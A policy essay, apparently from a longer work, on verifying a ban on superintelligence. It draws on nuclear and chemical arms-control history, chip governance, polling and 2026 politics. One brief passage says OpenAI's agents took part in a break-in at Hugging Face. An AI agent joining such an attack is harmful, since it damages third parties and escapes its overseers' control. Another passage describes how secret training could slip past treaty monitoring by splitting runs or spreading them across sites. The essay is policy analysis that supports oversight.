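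The same formula shows how much of this work a country has already done if it has partly enriched uranium. To make 1 kg at 90%, it needs 26.6 kg at 3.67%, which takes 124 units to produce, or 64% of the total. If it starts from uranium at 20% instead, it needs 4.6 kg, which takes 174 units to produce, or 90%. The early stages take the most work because they handle the most material. By the time the uranium reaches 3.67%, the plant has discarded 192 of the 217 kg of tails.

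One significant quantity is 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. The table shows how long a plant with a capacity of 5,000 separative work units a year would take to produce that much, assuming it always left 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails and lost no time rearranging its centrifuges.

| Starting material | Work already done | Work left (units) | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0% | 5,360 | 13 months |
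| 3.67% | 64% | 1,920 | 4.6 months |
| 20% | 90% | 510 | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 98% | 130 | 9 days |

A ban that applied only at 90% enrichment would give almost no warning. A country could legally stockpile uranium enriched to 60%, then raise it to 90% between two monthly inspections.

### The Iran agreement

In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, which is enough for power stations, to keep at most 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride (about 203 kg of uranium), and to use only about 5,000 centrifuges of an early type for enrichment. American officials said these limits would lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year.

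The limit on the stock mattered as much as the limit on enrichment. Iran would have needed about 740 kg of uranium at 3.67% to make a significant quantity at 90%. The permitted stock would have provided little more than a quarter of that, and the rest would have had to come from natural uranium. If each centrifuge did one separative work unit a year, breakout would have taken about 10.6 months with the permitted stock, compared with less than five months with an unlimited stock at 3.67%.

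The inspections also covered earlier stages. Baker explains that under the agreement, the IAEA monitored uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuges, and Iran needed approval through the UN Security Council for many nuclear imports. A secret enrichment plant would have needed secret supplies of both uranium and machines. Most of these measures were due to expire after 10 to 25 years.

The agreement fell apart after the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran then enriched more uranium, and to higher levels. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that this could be enough for ten bombs, although IAEA head Rafael Grossi stressed that Iran did not necessarily have a bomb.

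Before the bombing, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported in November 2026 that they could no longer verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or find another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of the highly enriched material, but 17 months had passed without one.

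IAEA inspectors have also never seen Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, a day before inspectors were due to visit. The bombing began on the day of the planned visit, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

A second war began in February 2026. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By mid-November inspectors had regained access only to the Bushehr power station, and Iran argued that it did not have to accept full monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack.

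The limits on enrichment lengthened breakout time while the governments involved observed them. The agreement ended because a government openly left it, not because inspectors missed cheating. The bombing also suggests a risk in enforcing an AI ban by sabotage, since an attack on a data centre might destroy the chips there but lead the country to expel inspectors and hide its other chips.

### Cheating that inspectors missed or could not stop

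The worst failure of nuclear inspections was in Iraq, which nearly built a bomb while the IAEA was inspecting its declared facilities. Part of its secret weapons programme was in buildings next to those facilities. Other governments discovered the programme only after defeating Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Libya, Syria and Iran also built secret facilities that routine inspections missed. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, several years before the IAEA concluded that it had "very likely" been one.

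After Iraq, the IAEA negotiated Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit undeclared sites in countries that accept the protocols. Baker finds no major failure under this stronger system, but describes it as nearly untested. The system is also slow. For 2021, the agency had not finished evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries covered had undeclared nuclear activities. The agency still relies heavily on tips from national intelligence services, and inspectors would presumably need such tips just as much to find secret data centres.

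In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. Negotiations and a temporary freeze followed, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Governments had 14 years after the first warning, so an earlier trigger would not have helped unless they had been willing and able to enforce it.

The chemical convention has had a similar failure. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine as weapons in 2017 and 2018. Chlorine is not on any of the convention's three schedules because so much ordinary industry depends on it. The convention's general ban still covered using chlorine as a weapon, but Russia repeatedly used its Security Council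 veto to protect Syria.

Both treaties have nevertheless achieved a great deal. Member states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of this stockpile in 2023. According to a count Baker cites, seven countries pursued nuclear weapons after joining the NPT without them, and none built a bomb while it was a member. Inspections were only one reason, since war, sanctions and changes of government also ended some of these programmes.

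### How AI chips resemble uranium

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, partly because it helps identify policies that would fail. Many of the writers she reviews prefer controlling chips, which inspectors can count, to monitoring software.

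*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips and nuclear material both have civilian and military uses, require large investments and come from a few suppliers. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced types of chip. A register could follow each chip from the factory until it is destroyed. Chips could also help to prove where they are by answering messages from trusted servers. The reply cannot travel faster than light, so the time it takes limits how far away the chip can be. The paper cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

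*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement, modelled on the NPT, in which countries would commit not to export large quantities of advanced chips to states that had failed to comply with safeguards. This would make it harder to build a secret cluster, though it would do little about chips a country made itself.

Baker concludes that governments could verify rules on very large training runs about as well as they verified nuclear agreements, if they first developed ways to check chips without exposing companies' data and set up an initial inspection system that they could expand later. The IAEA expanded in this way, starting with research reactors, then covering all declared facilities and eventually looking for secret ones. He estimates that inspections would cost about the same as nuclear ones, or less. If he is right, governments should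 begin inspecting data centres well before they need to stop anyone.

Three years later, the first preparation is still incomplete. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes physical inspections and export controls as usable now. But a treaty would depend most on meters that count a chip's operations, proof of how a company trained a model, and off-switches built into chips, all of which need more research. Baker also expects countries to disclose where their data centres are, since the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed their nuclear bases to each other. But a weaker country might refuse after seeing Iran's declared nuclear sites attacked.

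### Where the comparison breaks down

Inspectors can measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample, and a rival government's experts can check the result. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that there is no equivalent way to detect harmful AI behaviour before it happens. Research on models' internal workings does not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. A treaty could count chips or operations instead, but those counts measure only the computing resources that went into a model.

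The IAEA bases its estimates of conversion time on decades of experience with weapons that several countries have built. Nobody knows the equivalent time for superintelligence, and estimates of the window between human-level AI and superintelligence range from hours to decades. An inspection schedule based on the shortest estimate would be impossibly demanding, while one based on the longest might miss the whole transition.

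About 90% of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is also done by the time it reaches 20% enrichment. By contrast, if each generation of AI models takes ten times as much training compute as the last, the newest model accounts for about 90% of the total across all generations, so an inspector who monitored only computation would see most of the work at the end. The comparison with uranium is closer if a company has finished the main training run and needs only post-training. If post-training takes a tenth as much compute as the main run, about 91% of the computation is already complete.

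Efficiency is a more serious difference. Better centrifuges work faster and use less electricity, but producing 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% will always take 193 units under the conditions given earlier. The computation needed for a given level of AI performance, by contrast, may fall threefold every year. If the enrichment figure fell that fast, it would be 0.8 after five years, and the plant in the enrichment table could produce a bomb's worth from natural uranium in less than two days. Unlike the enrichment limit, a compute limit therefore has to fall over time.

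Uranium also cannot be in two places at once. Inspectors can check a country's records with simple accounting:

*missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock.*

The same sum would reveal missing chips but not a stolen model, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original behind. Hatz notes that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

Secret work on AI may also be harder to find. Enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect and analyse, whereas chips leave no such trace. Large data centres are conspicuous because they use a lot of electricity, but a developer could divide a training run among many small ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that the 5.8 × 10^23 operations used to train BLOOM, an open language model, could be disguised as 58 runs of 10^22 operations each. Runs slightly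 smaller than that could escape both the declarations and the cluster monitoring in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Developers have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and connected by the ordinary internet. In one project, the computers had to exchange results only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether such methods can produce frontier models, but if they did, a treaty that relied on finding large clusters would become weaker.

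Finally, civilian demand for AI is far larger than civilian demand for highly enriched uranium, so chemical controls are a better model here than nuclear ones. They let companies produce triethanolamine, a shampoo ingredient, by the tonne and concentrate inspections on large factories and on chemicals closer to a weapon. But a shampoo factory has to take further steps to turn triethanolamine into nitrogen mustard, whereas a data centre can switch from serving customers to training a model with the same chips.

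Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict how quickly chips can exchange data, so that the chips could run existing models but not easily train large new ones. The restriction would help inspectors tell permitted work from forbidden work. It would be less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication between chips.

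## What an earlier trigger costs in political support

A ban with an earlier trigger might be harder to pass because more companies, customers and researchers would have something to lose. Limits on how quickly chips can exchange data, like most other rules that apply early, would affect many businesses that have no plans to build a superintelligence. A ban triggered by superintelligence itself would take no product off the market today, so people who agree on little else can support it.

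### Adoption and effectiveness

A rough comparison of two bans needs only two probabilities for each:

*chance of success = chance of adoption × chance of working if adopted.*

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that legislators are four times as likely to adopt an endpoint ban as a ban triggered by automated AI research.

| Ban | Chance of adoption | Works if the window is short | Success, short window | Works if the window is long | Success, long window |
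|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint ban | 40% | 5% | 2% | 30% | 12% |
| Ban triggered by automated AI research | 10% | 50% | 5% | 60% | 6% |

An earlier trigger is better if it raises the chance that the ban works once adopted by a larger factor than it lowers the chance of adoption. This is the case when the window is short, even though the earlier trigger is unpopular, because the endpoint ban would nearly always apply too late. The endpoint ban does better when the window is long, because it is more likely to pass. People who agree about the politics can therefore still disagree about the trigger if they expect windows of different lengths.

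TechRadar points out that AI companies' valuations depend on investors expecting further breakthroughs, so a credible, permanent endpoint ban could also cost them a lot, even if every current product stayed on sale.

### Polls on bans, pauses and regulation

The survey that the Future of Life Institute released with its Statement comes closest to measuring how much political support an earlier trigger would lose. The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

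According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Support was seven points lower, at 57%, when the line was drawn at expert-level AI, which is roughly human level. Support for a permanent ban fell further, from 30% for superhuman AI to 17% for expert-level AI.

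The full results, in the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), also divide respondents by their scores on a quiz about what AI can already do. Among the top-scoring quarter, 72% opposed superhuman AI under current conditions and 71% opposed expert-level AI. The two figures may be so close because these respondents expected expert-level AI to lead to superhuman AI.

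The survey does not isolate the effect of the trigger, because the two descriptions listed different abilities and respondents rated different benefits and risks for each. Both technologies were hypothetical, so nobody had to consider giving up a product they already used. A proper test would randomly vary only the bill's trigger between respondents. None of the 2026 polls discussed here did that.

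Two of those polls come from organisations with a position on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute put a list of principles to 1,004 likely voters on 19–20 February for *AI Principles* (2026). The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June for *AI Toplines* (2026). Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar proposal and released its results on 9 September, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

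Quinnipiac University published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* reports that the university polled 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* includes the answers about the pace of development.

| Poll, 2026 | Proposal | For | Against |
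|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February | Prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support | 69% | 9% |
| Future of Life Institute, February | AI must not be designed to self-replicate, "autonomously self-improve", resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | 76% | 6% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Companies should not build AI "smarter than humans" until they can demonstrate control | 82% | 8% |
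| AI Policy Institute, June | For now, ban AI "more powerful than those currently in existence", or have no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | The same ban, or mandatory guardrails | 21% | 66% |
| Data for Progress, September | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% | 25% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | Pause powerful AI until its safety can be assessed | 30% | 47% slow down, 14% same pace, 5% faster |

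The ban on anything more powerful than today's AI has the earliest trigger in the table. It won by 46 points against no regulation and lost by 45 against guardrails (compulsory safety and security measures). In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute interprets support for the ban more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as a demand for prohibition. That seems right. The comparison with guardrails is also the more realistic one, because in Congress a ban with an early trigger would compete with milder bills.

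The difference between 82% and 21% doesn't measure how much support an earlier trigger would lose, because the 82% agreed with a statement offered without an alternative, and people tend to agree with statements that sound sensible. The 2025 survey has the same weakness, since people who supported an immediate pause on advanced AI could also support milder approaches. The pause had 64% support, the same share that wanted to prevent or delay superhuman AI. When Quinnipiac made people choose, only 30% preferred a pause to a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

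Some early triggers may not reduce political support. The rule against AI designed to copy itself, improve itself or resist shutdown was seven points more popular than the prohibition of superintelligence, although it would apply sooner. The mention of weapons of mass destruction probably helped. Customers would also give up almost nothing under this rule, whereas they would give up better products under a limit on how powerful AI may become.

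Restrictions on new data centres apply even earlier and are popular. 최 reports that 72% of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll opposed a new data centre in their area, up from 65% in March. Much of the opposition is about electricity prices and jobs. People who object to their power bills may have no view on superintelligence, and a company could win some of them over by paying for its own power supply. When the AI Policy Institute asked about a local data centre with safety rules and job protection instead of one with no AI rules, support for banning it fell from 57% to 38%.

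### The politics of a ban up to December 2026

An unusually wide range of people have signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Fortune (2025) names Steve Bannon, a strategist allied with President Trump, and Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Bush and Obama. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* adds five Nobel laureates and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Fewer of them would probably have signed a text that triggered a ban at a specified amount of computation.

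Politicians were more cautious about an immediate halt. Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president whether they supported Sanders's call to stop building machines that humans cannot control (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, August 2026). None embraced it, almost none criticised it, and about half did not reply. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, answered, "A pause is fine — but then what?"

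Some employees of AI companies went further than the candidates. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind among the supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill, which would halt much of their own employers' work. Scholz, who said he was not speaking for Google, thinks the most likely result of the current course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Such endorsements make it harder for companies to dismiss the bill's supporters as ignorant of the technology, though a few of them don't show what most employees think.

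The companies' leaders want something less strict. Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating with other countries. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him. OpenAI has since described raising limits on AI gradually as safety techniques improve, an approach that TechRadar contrasts with Sanders's permanent ban. Companies may therefore resist an early trigger less if it requires them to wait for approval rather than stop permanently.

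President Trump has rejected even a slowdown. Common Dreams reports that he told the United Nations he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". He also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, which could confuse debate about banning superintelligence.

Trump's position is unpopular. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in an Associated Press and NORC poll from 24 to 28 September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it. But the Democrats had not gained much from this. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

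The Democrats won the midterm elections in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, wrote that a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence must be at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1", according to The Standard. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders intends to reintroduce his when the new one convenes in January. Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Until his term ends in January 2029, the bill's chances depend on Trump changing his mind or on many Republicans voting against him. Their voters might not object, since 63% of Republicans in the Data for Progress poll supported the proposal. But AI companies spent heavily on the midterms, and support in a poll may not translate into votes in the Senate.

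In July, before most of these events, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, proposed a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread its development over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Companies would disclose everything except their weights so that outsiders could check their work. The plan restrains development throughout, so it does not depend on recognising one decisive moment, but it would require major commitments from two rival governments. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would work "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

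Recommending an unpopular measure can also make it less unpopular, and so more likely to be adopted. In late 2025, Sanders became the first member of Congress to support a moratorium on data centres, and most Democrats who were asked about it rejected it. By August 2026, candidates from both parties were calling for state-level pauses, and New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centres.

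### Agreeing on a late trigger and moving it earlier

Supporters of an endpoint ban can hope to get the best of both, by passing a ban with a late trigger now and moving the trigger earlier once the danger is more obvious. With the short-window numbers from the first table, the chance of success would be

*40% × (chance of moving it in time × 50% + chance of not moving it in time × 5%).*

This is better than the 5% from demanding the earlier trigger at the outset if legislators have more than a one-in-six chance of moving the trigger in time.

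Countries have tightened an agreement in this way before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Within five years, governments had agreed to phase those chemicals out by 1996. But chemical manufacturers were developing substitutes, and AI companies have none for more capable AI.

Anthropic's experience suggests that promises about a distant threshold can weaken as it approaches. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in a new version of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. A legislature could face the same pressure to abandon a late trigger, because by the time companies neared it, more jobs and investment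 would depend on letting them pass it.

The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic would have paused alone, while a law would also stop its American competitors, removing much of the reason for breaking the promise. Foreign competitors would still be a reason to loosen a national law. Anthropic was also still sometimes willing to wait after dropping the pledge, as it showed in November by delaying its next main training run for six weeks.

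The incidents of 2026 are evidence that an earlier trigger could still win political support. OpenAI stopped some of its training after the break-in at Hugging Face, and Sanders cited the attack when he announced his bill, according to Axios. Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue in The Argument that voters treat AI's dangers as theoretical until they see the effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Yank-Jacobs worries that it may take a crisis to change voters' minds.

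But public support for preventing superintelligence was already high. In a September 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans, 63% said regulation should aim to actively prevent it, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. The later figures of 64%, 69% and 68% come from differently worded questions, but they don't suggest a large shift. The incidents probably did more to make companies and politicians act on the public's concern than to increase it.

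Those actions were also limited, since the companies' pauses were short and the White House accord was voluntary. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had taken part in the attack, so more than five months will have passed without a new federal law by the time Sanders can reintroduce his bill. That is over half of the ten-month window in the fastest case considered earlier, where r is 2. Moving the trigger after an incident also requires an incident that is serious enough to alarm legislators but leaves them able to act.

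### False reassurance

Passing an endpoint ban could make a stricter law less likely. Legislators could tell voters that they had banned superintelligence, although no company would have to change anything for years. Every proposal for an earlier trigger would then have to compete with a law already in force. The polls on data centres are slight evidence of this danger, since support for a ban fell by 19 points once respondents had a milder option.

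Something similar happened with nuclear tests. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all tests except those underground. Public alarm about radioactive fallout faded, but the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments did not conclude a treaty against all tests until 1996.

The risk of false reassurance is more a reason for legislators to present an endpoint ban carefully than to vote against it. A ban would at least establish that building superintelligence is wrong, which would give campaigners a standard to hold companies to and might discourage some investors. Legislators could reduce the risk of complacency by attaching duties that begin at once, such as requiring companies to report how much of their AI research they have automated. These reports would also give officials evidence to justify an earlier trigger.

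### Powers prepared in advance

Legislators could also give officials standing powers to use later without a new law. The statute would specify what records officials can demand, what evidence justifies an order to stop, and how long the order lasts. Legislators would also have to fund inspectors before they were needed. Companies could keep working in the meantime, so the immediate loss of political support would be closer to that of an endpoint ban than a pause.

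The main benefit of giving officials standing powers is a faster decision. In the earlier hypothetical example, a precursor trigger left 11 months for a nine-month response, including three months to decide. If the decision took six months because Congress had to pass a law, the response would take 12 months and the ban would come a month too late. If officials with standing powers decided in two weeks, the response would take six and a half months, leaving four and a half to spare.

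Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults dated 13 July, found that 80% supported federal authority to block a risky AI system. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems three days later, so the attack cannot explain the result. Support might be lower for blocking a particular product that people use every day.

Standing powers are useless, however, if the people who hold them don't want to use them. A president who shared Trump's views could sign no orders at all. A law could instead stop work above a certain level automatically unless officials certify that it is safe. A hostile administration might then certify everything, but it would have to do so publicly and take responsibility for the result.

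The Standard reports that under the Sanders-Casar bill, the head of the new department would adjust the trigger, a threshold of 10^25 operations, every year. Regular reductions could offset improvements in algorithms, but a department head who wanted larger training runs could raise the threshold instead. Congress could prevent that by letting the department lower the threshold on its own but requiring a congressional vote to raise it.

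Officials might also misuse such powers, for example to punish a company whose owner had criticised the president. Time limits and appeals to a court would offer some protection. But a lawsuit that suspended an order for five weeks could defeat a ban in the fastest case, so the order would have to stay in force while the court heard the appeal. A company with good grounds for appeal would then lose some weeks of work, and companies' lawyers would object to this when Congress debated the bill.
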